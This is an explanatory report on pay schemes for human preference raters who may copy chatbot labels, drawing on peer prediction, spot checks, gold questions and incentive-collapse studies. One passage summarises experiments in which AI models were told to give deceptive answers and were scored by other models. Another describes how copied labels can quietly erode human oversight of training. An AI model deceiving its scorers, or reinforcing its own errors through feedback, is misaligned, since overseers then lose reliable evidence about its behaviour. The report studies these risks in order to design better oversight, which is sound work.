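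A model does more harm when it makes the same mistakes as people, because its labels then match theirs even where both are wrong. Shared mistakes also violate Zhang and colleagues' assumption that careful judgements and low-effort signals are related only through the right answer.

The buyer can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key if the questions are logically related. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of AI models opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. But if both accept only the false claim, the buyer can't tell them from two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that counting the double contradictions gives the highest lower bound on shared error that anyone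 can get from the answers alone.

A buyer of preference comparisons could similarly show each pair twice, with the sides swapped, to detect raters copying a model's answers. This would catch little copying from a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely changes its choice when the sides are swapped.

### How alike are people and models?

Shi and colleagues measured how much mistakes overlap across their eight sets of safety-related tasks. The errors of unaided three-person committees correlated with a model's at 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.60.

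A formula in Gorbett and colleagues' paper converts a correlation into the share of items that both judges get wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the running example, the rater and the model are each wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of comparisons. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.41, both are wrong on 10.6%. The two also agree more often (81% of the time instead of 68%), but the labels they agree on are right only 87% of the time instead of 94%.

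The 0.41 figure isn't a direct estimate for preference comparisons. Shi and colleagues pooled tasks of very different difficulty, and two judges who both struggle with the hard tasks will have correlated errors even if they reason differently. Many of the tasks also had more than two possible answers, so both judges could give different wrong answers. A single rater's errors are more random than a committee's, so the correlation for individual raters is probably lower.

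On seven of the eight datasets, unaided human committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. In the preference comparisons, the committees' advantage was on pairs of nearly identical replies. When a committee and Sonnet disagreed about such a pair, the committee matched the user's choice 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. On the other pairs, Sonnet matched it 75 times and the committee 28. If this pattern held more widely, a buyer could send people the close calls, but careful raters also agree least on those comparisons and so earn least from them.

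Research on scientific peer review has had mixed results. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how closely reviewers' scores agreed on 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means scores at opposite ends of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to the average human reviewer (0.882) than a held-out human reviewer was (0.835), while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were further away. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a much wider gap between people and an earlier AI reviewer, whose scores had a correlation of 0.161 with human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.412 for a human.

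Models have improved since then, but the two studies also measured different things. A reviewer who gave every paper the average score would do well on closeness, but their scores wouldn't correlate with anyone else's. Peer prediction rewards correlation, so Sonnet's closeness doesn't show that a reviewer who copied it would earn a higher reward than an honest one.

### Models resemble each other more

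The evidence that models share mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate or share characteristics. On one benchmark, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

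To allow for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured

(observed agreement − agreement expected from accuracy) / (1 − agreement expected from accuracy)

A score of zero means the two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. This version of the measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so it can distinguish a narrow disagreement from a confident one. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

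Conditioned CA works better when the buyer's model resembles the one raters copy, but the two must be very similar before careful work outscores copying. In the running example, they had to agree on about 94% of comparisons. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with errors as strongly correlated as Sonnet's and Gemini's, agree on only about 87%.

Choosing models from different companies does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the overlap between their errors.

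### Where the resemblance comes from

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same facts, tastes and mistakes. People wrote much of that text, so models have something in common with raters before anyone collects a label.

Training on human feedback makes a model's answers even more like raters' answers, because a reward model is trained to predict which answer raters will choose. A perfect reward model would reproduce what people agree on, including their shared mistakes. If raters could query a chatbot trained this way, its labels would resemble other people's labels about as much as a careful rater's do. The better RLHF works, then, the harder it is to detect raters who copy a model's labels. Zhang and colleagues point to research on training models to emulate human experts, and they expect the gap between models and people to keep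 shrinking.

People's judgments can also move towards the models'. In Shi and colleagues' study, assisted raters shared more of the model's errors than unaided raters did, even within a single session. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work may come to share its idea of a good answer, and would then give the same answer as the chatbot without consulting it. It is hard to establish whether this has happened to feedback raters, partly because few unexposed people remain to compare them with.

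### Honest raters who agree with the model

A rater who does the work and shares the model's view looks much like a copier. Suppose one careful rater in the running example is as accurate as everyone else, but their mistakes have a correlation of ρ with the model's. If the other raters' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, this rater's score under conditioned CA is

0.115 × (1 − ρ)

If a rater's mistakes have a correlation of 0.41 with the model's, the rater scores 0.068, about three fifths of the score of equally accurate colleagues. At a correlation of 1, the score is zero. If every rater's mistakes correlate with the model's at 0.41 and are otherwise unrelated, each rater scores 0.040. The payment needed to cover 50 cents of effort then rises from $4.34 to about $12.50 per point, even though the raters' accuracy hasn't changed.

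The low pay is defensible, since these raters give the buyer less new information. Treating it as a judgement on the person is harder to defend. A buyer who dismissed low scorers would gradually select for people whose answers differ from the model's, which biases the sample if the raters are supposed to represent the public.

The rule can also pay raters to give an answer they don't believe. Suppose a rater has seen the model choose A, which makes A 80% likely to be better. The rater then reads both candidates, finds weak evidence for B, and now thinks A is 65% likely to be better. Their honest answer is still A. But a careful partner will say A only 59% of the time on this comparison (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2), compared with 68% across all comparisons that the model labelled A. The expected score is therefore −0.09 for reporting A and +0.09 for reporting B.

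In effect, the rule pays raters for what their own reading adds to the model's label, not for their overall conclusion. A rater who hadn't seen the label would have leaned towards B and could have said so honestly. The buyer can avoid this conflict by collecting the rater's answer before showing any AI output. But a rater who has worked with a chatbot for months may be able to guess its choice, and disagreeing with it on close calls would then pay better than answering honestly.

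### Using a language model to score written answers

Raters who write critiques give the buyer more to work with than a choice between A and B. The 2005 version of peer prediction was impractical for text, because the buyer had to know how likely every possible review was, given every other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to estimate this. Their basic rule scores a reviewer as follows:

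1. A language model rewrites two people's reviews of the same item as standard lists of judgements, to remove differences in style.
2. A second language model reads the first person's list and calculates the probability of producing the second person's list, one word or word fragment at a time.
3. The first person's score is the logarithm of that probability.

A specific criticism that the second reviewer also made will raise the score more than a general remark. But merely restating the paper's topic also raises the score slightly, because it makes the other review's vocabulary more predictable. The second rule also gives the scoring model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, so that repeating the abstract doesn't raise the score.

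Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium under both rules. The proof assumes that the scoring model predicts careful reviews accurately and that the other reviewer worked carefully. It also assumes, as Kong and Schoenebeck did, that a careful reviewer has all the information a lazy one has.

Lu and colleagues tested the rules on 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before chatbots were in common use, by replacing one of the human reviews with an AI's. Human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than those by the older GPT-3.5. But scores differed much more between individual reviews than between these averages. The differences were roughly bell-shaped, which implies that a human review outscores a GPT-4 review of the same paper about 56% of the time under the basic rule and 64% with the synopsis.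 A buyer using the synopsis would need about 20 reviews from each source to have a 95% chance of ranking the human higher.

### When the scorer resembles the copied model

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did the scoring in these tests, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the AI reviews. Lu and colleagues therefore didn't test a scorer that was the same model as the one being copied. (GPT-4 did rewrite its own reviews into the standard format, which didn't stop them from losing.)

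To see what might happen, suppose the raters in the running example submit only a label. Each rater's score is how much their label raises the natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer assigns to the other rater's label. The scorer's predictions are accurate for careful raters. In one case the scorer starts without an answer of its own, and in the other it is the model that raters copy.

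| Scoring model | Both raters careful | One copies, the other is careful (score of the copier) | Both copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with no view | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.307 |
| Is the copied model | 0.034 | −0.019 | 0.117 |

Similarity between the raters' and the model's answers helps against a lone copier, whose label repeats what the scorer started with. If all the raters copy, it doesn't ensure that they earn less than careful raters would. The scorer's predictions assume that careful people often disagree, so it rewards each match between copiers. Conditioned CA avoids this when the labels are noiseless, because it measures how often the raters give each answer and subtracts the matches expected from those rates. Lu and colleagues didn't test a group of copiers, since the other reviewer in their tests was always a person.

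A scorer could also be biased when it reads text from a model that resembles it. For models that don't reveal their probabilities, an alternative version of the basic rule uses a chatbot to score how strongly one review supports or contradicts each point in another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models' answers to exam questions were correct, and every judge rated models that resembled it more favorably, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a more capable Llama model's. A scoring chatbot might similarly favor a model like itself when it compares points in reviews, though judging correctness is a different task.

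*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* tested a related scoring rule on groups of AI models, some of which were told to deceive. In one test, the scorer and the models it scored were copies of the same model. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 53% to 74% of questions, depending on the model. The average was about 63%, compared with about 69% when the scorer was a different model. Differences in model size may explain some of this modest gap.

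The mix of honest and deceptive participants mattered more. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, deceptive answers got higher scores than honest ones once at least two of the four copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter scorer, honest answers still got higher scores when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. According to the paper, this is because a weak scorer can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on whether the first participant's answer is informative.

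These results are encouraging for buyers who can't afford a scorer stronger than the chatbots that raters use. But the experiments used deceptive models, which generate arguments for wrong answers, and a critique copied from a chatbot is usually fluent, correct and not written to mislead. The experiments don't show whether a small scorer would rate a person's critique above a copied one.

### When copied labels train the next model

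Copied labels that get past the scoring go into the training data. In the running example, careful raters choose the right answer on 80% of the comparisons that the copied model gets wrong, and copiers never do. Once copiers supply more than 37.5% of the labels, most of the labels on these comparisons are wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, a reward model fitted to the labels will learn to score the favored answers higher, and the next chatbot will produce more of them.

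Shared mistakes lower that threshold. If careful raters' errors have a correlation of 0.41 with the model's, the raters choose the right answer on only 47% of the comparisons the model gets wrong, so most of their labels on those comparisons are wrong even before anyone copies the model. Shi and colleagues warn that if assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, human-reviewed feedback could still reward unsafe behaviour.

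The next round then starts from a worse position, because raters who consult the new chatbot get the same mistakes back, perhaps with better arguments. The chatbot has also learned from labels that included copied answers, so it agrees more with the existing data. A buyer who uses that data to work out how careful raters answer will therefore find copiers more convincing.

There is little direct evidence on whether this loop occurs in practice or how fast it runs. In the closest experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. This fits the idea that a model learns little from labels produced by a near-copy of itself, but the experiment included only one round of training and no human raters.

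Several things could interrupt the loop. Careful raters still supply corrections, developers change their models for reasons unrelated to feedback, and raters may copy a competitor's chatbot that makes somewhat different mistakes. But a developer may not notice that the loop has started. In the running example, careful raters agree with the model on 68% of comparisons. If half of them start copying it, agreement rises to 84%, and a developer who uses agreement with raters to measure quality will record a 16-point improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

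## Do a few trusted checks work better than comparing raters with each other?

A buyer who looks only at labels may not be able to tell whether raters agree with a model because the model is right or because they are copying it. A spot check adds outside evidence. Someone the buyer trusts judges a randomly chosen comparison, and the rater's pay depends on whether their answer matches that judgment, regardless of what other raters submitted.

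Trusted people are too expensive to do all the rating, so Gao and colleagues compared payment rules by how many trusted checks each one needs. Their 2016 paper, subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", found that adding peer prediction increased the number of checks, although they had expected it to reduce the number.

### A flat sum and a few checks

In the simplest rule, the buyer checks each comparison with probability p and pays for a match. If there is no check, the rater gets a flat sum whatever they answered. Careful and careless raters get the same flat sum, so it has no effect on which of the two pays better. What matters is the pay for checked answers, and careful work breaks even when

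p × (average checked pay for careful work − average checked pay for the best effortless answer) = cost of effort

This is Lemma 1 in the paper. If the buyer checks more often than that, careful work is a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. Peer prediction can't guarantee this, because it scores each rater against the others.

Suppose a match with the trusted answer pays $1, careful work costs 2 cents of effort, and careful raters match 80% of the time.

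| How often a copied label matches the trusted answer | What careful work adds to checked pay | Share of comparisons to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 cents | 7% |
| 70% | 10 cents | 20% |
| 78% | 2 cents | 100% |
| 80% | nothing | no rate is enough |

A larger prize reduces the number of checks in the first three rows. At $10 a match, for example, 20% becomes 2%. A larger prize makes no difference in the last row, the running example, where the model is exactly as accurate as a careful rater. This is because checks reward accuracy, so effort earns more only if it makes the rater more accurate.

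Gao and colleagues accept this limit. They write that if the low-effort signal tracked quality perfectly, no amount of checking would make anyone do the work, and the buyer wouldn't want them to. That is reasonable for essay grades, but a buyer of preference labels may want evidence that is independent of the model.

The table assumes that the trusted person is always right. If they are right only 80% of the time, a careful rater matches them on 68% of comparisons, and a rater who copies the 70% model matches them on 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the buyer has to check 33% of comparisons instead of 20%.

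Paying raters simply for matching the trusted answer can also reward a rater who reads nothing. In the harmfulness example, someone who always says "harmless" is right 90% of the time, while a careful rater is right only 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues' checks therefore subtract chance matches, as correlated agreement (CA) does. They do this by comparing the rater's answer to one task with the trusted answer to another. The careful rater then averages 0.108, and the one who always says "harmless" gets zero.

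Two of the three researchers had already used flat pay with checks in a large university class where students graded one another and teaching assistants did the checking. They report that it worked well over three years.

### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

The buyer could still check some comparisons but pay for the rest by peer prediction instead of a flat sum. The buyer wants the equilibrium in which everyone works carefully to be Pareto dominant, meaning that no rater would be better off in another equilibrium. The obvious alternative is the equilibrium in which everyone submits the same low-effort signal, and the buyer can deal with it in two ways.

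One option is to check so often that a copier would rather start working even if everyone else kept copying. Careful work gains that rater as much on checked comparisons as it would under flat pay, but it loses them money on unchecked ones because they no longer match their colleagues. The checks have to make up for this loss as well as the effort, so the buyer needs at least as many checks as under flat pay.

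The other option is to leave the copying equilibrium in place but make the careful one pay better. If all the raters switch to careful work together, they again gain on checked comparisons. But they earn less on unchecked comparisons, because they agree with each other less often than they did when copying, and the checks have to make up for that loss too.

This is the argument for Theorem 3. The theorem assumes that if careful work took no effort and the buyer made no checks, copying together would be an equilibrium and would pay at least as well as careful work. CA and the other rules that Gao and colleagues examined all meet this condition.

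The next table shows the checking rates needed when the copied label is right 70% of the time. Raters earn $1 for each match on a check and $1 for each peer-score point, and effort costs them 2 cents. For conditioned CA, the buyer has the exact label that raters copy.

| Pay for unchecked comparisons | Careful work pays if colleagues are careful | A careful crowd earns more than a copying crowd | Careful work pays even if colleagues copy |
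|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CA | 0% | 81% | 83% |
| Conditioned CA | 0% | 0% | 20% |

CA needs four times as many checks as a flat sum to make copying together unattractive, which is the paper's point. But in the first column, where raters start out careful and expect their colleagues to stay careful, CA needs no checks and a flat sum still needs 20%. The theorem doesn't show that peer prediction is worse in this situation, because it requires the equilibrium where raters are careful to beat every other equilibrium. A buyer who thinks copying is unlikely to spread could accept a weaker standard.

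Conditioned CA came years later and doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because raters who copy perfectly earn nothing under it. A careful crowd therefore earns more than a copying one even without checks. Breaking up a crowd that already copies still requires a 20% check rate, the same as under flat pay. Conditioned CA also keeps working when the model is 80% accurate and checks no longer help, provided the buyer runs the right model.

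Another way to reduce the number of trusted checks is to arrange raters in a tree, as in a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao and colleagues describe. Trusted people check only the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above. The checks give the top layer a reason to be careful, which gives the second layer a reason too, and so on down. But raters have to know which layer they are in, and a comparison with a fallible colleague is weaker evidence than one with a reliable expert.

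### How many checks is a peer score worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They point out that Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a checked answer, although a buyer who wants fewer checks can pay more for each. Gao and colleagues had in mind grades and points, which cost the buyer nothing but are limited in size. Gao and colleagues also add up pay task by task, whereas a tournament, which pays raters by rank, can often get the same effort for less money.

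The remaining objection is that the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. Theorem 3 applies only to peer rules under which copying would pay better than careful work even if effort were free. If effort were free, any positive rate of checking would make careful work pay better, so these rules are worth no more than having no checks at all. Xu and colleagues still call low-effort signals a potentially "very strong critique" of peer prediction. Their example is a rater who judges chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than judging whether they are true.

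Xu and colleagues propose measuring any scoring rule by its spot check equivalence, which is the share of tasks that a buyer would have to check against the right answers to do equally well. A value of 1 means that the rule is as good as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random. Performance can be measured by the total pay needed to sustain a given level of effort, or by how closely scores track the quality of people's work. Xu and colleagues prove that scores which track quality better also motivate the same effort for less pay in a tournament, provided there are many raters and scores follow bell curves.

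In their simulations, 50 raters each did 50 of 500 tasks, with accuracy modelled on a real crowdsourcing dataset. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, CA was as effective as checking slightly less than half of the tasks. Output agreement and the peer truth serum were as effective as checking more than 60%. CA improved when each rater did more tasks, because the buyer could estimate chance agreement better, while the two simpler rules stayed the same. All three were of little use when everyone made little effort, because comparing raters with careless colleagues produces mostly random scores.

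These values may not apply to feedback work, because simulated raters who made no effort answered at random, and no rater had a chatbot. If they did apply, they would be impressive, because a peer score can be calculated without an expert.

Xu and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the value without right answers, by adding noise to one rater's labels and seeing how far the score falls. A buyer worried about copying could instead replace the rater's labels with a model's. In the running example, with a model that is right 70% of the time, this lowers the rater's CA score from 0.18 to 0.12. After allowing for luck, CA is then as useful as checking about a quarter of the comparisons, as long as everyone else is careful. Once 14% of the others copy the same model, the replacement no longer lowers the score, and CA is no more useful than checking nothing.

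### Whose answer counts as right?

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted reports are noisy but unbiased measurements of a real quality. Many preference comparisons have no such quality to measure, and the trusted person is just reporting their own preference.

When people disagree about which answer is better, checking raters against an expert can reward copying a chatbot more than careful rating. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the rater and the expert are both drawn at random from this population. A careful rater who reports their own taste matches the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. A rater who copies a chatbot that is good at predicting majority taste always says A, and matches the expert 70% of the time. Replacing the expert with a panel's majority verdict makes the problem worse, because the copier then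 matches every time and the careful rater only 70% of the time.

If the expert tends to prefer the opposite answer from the raters, careful raters can score worse than if they had tossed a coin. An expert who picks B 70% of the time would agree with careful raters on only 42% of these comparisons.

Even without copying, checks on close calls reveal little about a rater's effort. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, a buyer needs 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to tell someone who is always careful from someone who tosses a coin on some of the comparisons. That range assumes the best possible test and exact knowledge of what share of people would prefer each answer, so a real expert would need more. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

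If each rater does 1,000 comparisons a week and the buyer assesses raters weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred comparisons per rater every week. Liu and colleagues note that a buyer who could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

### Asking the same rater twice

Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring, which repeats some comparisons to see whether a rater's answers match. If η is the share of comparisons that the rater judges carefully and the rest are coin tosses, the chance of a match is

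(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

The term δ allows for careful people changing their minds. Liu and colleagues often set it to 0.02, so that a fully careful rater matches their own earlier answer 99% of the time and a rater who flips a coin matches it 50% of the time. The formula for expert checks is the same, except that a measure of shared taste replaces 1 − δ. That measure is only 0.16 for a pair that splits people 70 to 30. If a rater is careful 90% of the time, one repeated comparison gives the buyer as much information about effort as roughly 165 expert checks on such pairs.

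Repeats also treat unusual tastes fairly. A rater with minority tastes will fail many expert checks, but can pass every repeat by being consistent.

Liu and colleagues then compared two ways to turn the results into pay, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measured how far each falls short of what the buyer could achieve if it could see effort directly. With proportional pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked or repeated comparisons, and no contract can shrink it at a faster rate. With a bonus, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling n therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay and to slightly less than half under a bonus.

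The bonus does worse because raters can partly ease off as extra checks make the test more precise. They can aim closer to the threshold and still expect to pass. The shortfall arises because luck makes pay uncertain, and raters who dislike that uncertainty want compensation for it. More checks reduce the uncertainty. If raters cared only about their average pay, the number of checks wouldn't matter in this model.

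All of these results assume that a careless rater answers at random, but a rater who copies a chatbot's answers will be much more consistent. If the chatbot is as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the benchmarks mentioned earlier, two runs on the same comparison will agree more than 90% of the time. A rater who saves the first answer and reuses it will give the same answer every time. A careful person who changes their answer on one repeated comparison in ten would look less consistent, so the buyer would rank the copier higher and pay them more.

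Repeats have the same weakness without AI. A rater who always picks the longer answer also passes every repeat, even if the buyer swaps the positions of the two answers. Repeats are good at catching people who click at random, but a buyer who relies on them to prevent copying could do harm by rewarding the most consistent source of answers.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the buyer mixes in with ordinary ones. The buyer can reuse it with many raters, which makes it cheaper than a fresh spot check. But a rater who recognises it can answer that question carefully and neglect the rest. Spot checks avoid this problem if the buyer chooses which tasks to check after the rater has answered.

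Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for golden questions in preference data. Almost everyone should agree on the answer, and the question should look like ordinary work. Their examples of pairs that fail the first requirement include two long histories of the bed with much the same content. A rater who chooses either one could be thinking carefully or guessing.

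To find suitable questions, they run a reward model over the dataset and take the pairs where it is most certain. They suggest that human experts could then filter the list. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. This is good evidence that the questions have clear answers, but it also shows how well a rater who copied a model's answers would do. The method picks comparisons that a model from 2024 could already answer, so a rater with a current chatbot should pass nearly all of them.

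These questions also come from the easier comparisons. A rater could judge the obvious ones, copy or guess on the close ones, and still earn the bonus. Buyers often want a person's opinion most on the close comparisons.

Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which of two chatbot answers was safer, for nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus, as in survey attention checks.

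| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven questions: passed both gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven questions: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the questions that told people which response to select. With 45 people in each group and seven answers per person, that difference could easily be chance. The instructed questions also had a design problem, because the required response was assigned at random. In one case, it was advice on how to hurt a former partner through social media. Someone who followed the main instruction and chose the safer answer would have failed the check and been counted as a poor rater.

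Nobody in the experiment worked without a bonus, so it can't show whether gold questions made people try harder. It shows only that people who got two clear questions right also tended to get seven other clear questions right. Chatbot users would probably have been in the top group, since picking the safer of two responses is easy for a modern model. They would also have passed the instructed questions, because a chatbot that reads the whole prompt can follow the instruction.

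For real projects, Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because raters can work together to identify a smaller set and share the answers. To catch raters who copy a chatbot, the buyer needs questions that have clear answers but that the chatbot gets wrong. Picking the questions on which a reward model is most confident is a poor way to find them.

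## Can pay for accuracy survive an AI that is almost always right?

Employers use gold questions and spot checks to pay raters for being right. If an AI is right 99 times out of 100, a rater who copies it collects nearly all of that pay, and checking every answer can add only the last 1%. As an AI becomes more reliable, an employer therefore has to pay people more to look for its mistakes, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025.

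According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer may give up on human oversight even where people and AI would do best together. The employer might limit or delay the AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

### What it costs to keep someone checking

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to a wider range of payment rules. In their model, a rater sees the AI's answer to each task and decides how hard to check it. The model has four parts:

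- The error rate, p, is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong.
- Effort, e, runs from 0 (submitting the AI's answer unchecked) to 1.
- The correction probability, q(e), is the chance that the rater finds and fixes a mistake if there is one.
- The cost, c(e), is what that effort is worth to the rater in money.

Raters in this model never change a right answer to a wrong one, so they submit a right answer with probability 1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

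Suppose the buyer pays a reward R for each right answer. Effort earns the rater more only when the AI is wrong, so a little extra effort is worth R × p times the resulting increase in q(e). The rater keeps adding effort until the next bit costs more than that. For a simple example, let q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 dollars, so that full effort costs 50 cents a task and half effort costs 12.5 cents. The rater then chooses

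e = R × p

| AI's error rate | Reward per right answer needed for effort of 0.5 | Rater's average pay per task | What a copier would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

In every row, checking earns the rater 25 cents more than copying. The rest of the money pays for answers that the AI had already got right. As the AI improves, the buyer gets fewer corrections for the money. When the AI's error rate is 10%, raters fix one mistake per 20 tasks, at a cost of $95 each. At 1%, they fix one per 200 tasks, at a cost of $9,950 each.

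By Theorem 3.1, this happens whenever pay rises linearly with the number of right answers and raters care only about their average pay. Keeping effort above a given level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C depends on that level. Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse. Checking fewer answers doesn't avoid it, because a buyer who checks one answer in ten has to pay ten times as much for each checked answer that is right, which leaves the average payment the same.

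Raters' effort depends on how often they think the AI is wrong. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who overrate an AI and find that these workers can cut their effort so much that a better AI lowers the combined output. In the example above, a rater offered $5 per right answer who thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time, when it is really wrong 10% of the time, will choose an effort of 0.05. That rater will catch one mistake in 20 instead of one in two.

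The model assumes that a rater who makes a full effort is always right, which favors accuracy pay. If raters make mistakes even at full effort, as in the spot-check example, pay for accuracy stops working as soon as the AI is as accurate as they are.

### Fines and all-or-nothing bonuses

Incentive collapse also depends on the buyer never charging raters for wrong answers. If the AI's error rate is 1%, the buyer could pay 50 cents for a right answer and charge $49.50 for a wrong one. The difference between the two is still $50, so the rater still chooses effort of 0.5, but the average payment falls from $49.75 to 25 cents. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that payments can't be negative. That seems reasonable, since few people would take a job in which one mistake costs them the pay for 99 right answers.

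Theorem 3.2 covers any rule that depends on which answers were right, including bonuses for reaching a target, as long as more right answers never reduce the pay. For a rater who cares only about average pay, the expected payment must be at least

C × log(1/p)

This grows much more slowly than 1/p, but it keeps growing as the error rate falls. In the example, the minimum is about 58 cents a task at an error rate of 10% and $1.15 at 1%.

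But the proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A buyer who knows the error rate can choose a rule for it and pay less than the theorem's minimum. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the buyer pays $82 for a batch of 100 tasks if every answer is right and nothing otherwise. The rater's best level of effort is again about 0.5. About 61% of batches will be perfect, so the average payment is about 50 cents a task. The buyer can pay this little because a rater who misses one mistake loses the pay for the whole batch.

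If the AI then improves to one mistake in 1,000, the same $82 sustains effort of less than 0.08, and the buyer would need batches of about 1,000 tasks to restore effort to 0.5 at a similar price. Raters may also object to earning nothing for 39% of their batches. The bigger problem is that the buyer has to know the right answer to every task, so it hardly needs raters.

### Are raters who share an AI independent?

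Yin and colleagues say that their result also covers paying raters for agreeing with each other. They reason that if the other raters are independent, their answers only add some luck to a payment that still depends on the rater's own accuracy. But raters who see the same AI's answers also see the same mistakes, and two raters who both leave a mistake uncorrected get paid for matching on a wrong answer.

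When the buyer simply pays for matches, sharing an AI makes the problem worse. If the other rater catches half of the AI's mistakes, correcting a mistake is as likely to break a match as to create one, so no reward can keep both raters at an effort of 0.5. If the other rater catches fewer than half, correcting mistakes lowers a rater's pay. Full effort by both raters can be an equilibrium, but only if the reward is at least 1/p dollars, where p is the AI's error rate. That is $10 at an error rate of 10% and $100 at 1%. Both raters copying the AI is always an equilibrium. Pay for matches therefore does collapse, but for a different reason than Yin and colleagues give.

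With conditioned CA, by contrast, if two raters correct every mistake and the buyer groups tasks by the AI label that both of them saw, their average score is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the AI's error rate. That is 0.18 at an error rate of 10% and about 0.02 at 1%. The price needed to sustain full effort rises from $5.56 to about $50.50 a point, but the scores shrink in proportion, so the raters' average pay is about $1 a task in both cases.

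Conditioned CA avoids the collapse because it can give negative scores, which work like fines. If the error rate is 1% and each comparison has one penalty task, a rater could lose $50 on one comparison. Adding a fixed fee large enough to rule out losses would bring the buyer's cost back up to about $50 a comparison. Averaging over many comparisons would usually allow a smaller fee.

### Planting mistakes

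Only 25 cents of the pay in the first table rewards checking, so Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus only on tasks where copying the AI gives the wrong answer. The buyer randomly picks a small share, ρ, of tasks to be sentinel tasks, where the AI's displayed answer is wrong and the buyer knows the right one. A rater who gets a sentinel task right earns a bonus, b. Raters know ρ and b, but not which tasks are sentinels.

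The buyer can make a sentinel task by altering the AI's answer before showing it to the rater. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the altered answers have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. The buyer can also reuse old tasks on which the AI made a mistake and a person corrected it. These mistakes are real, but there may be few of them.

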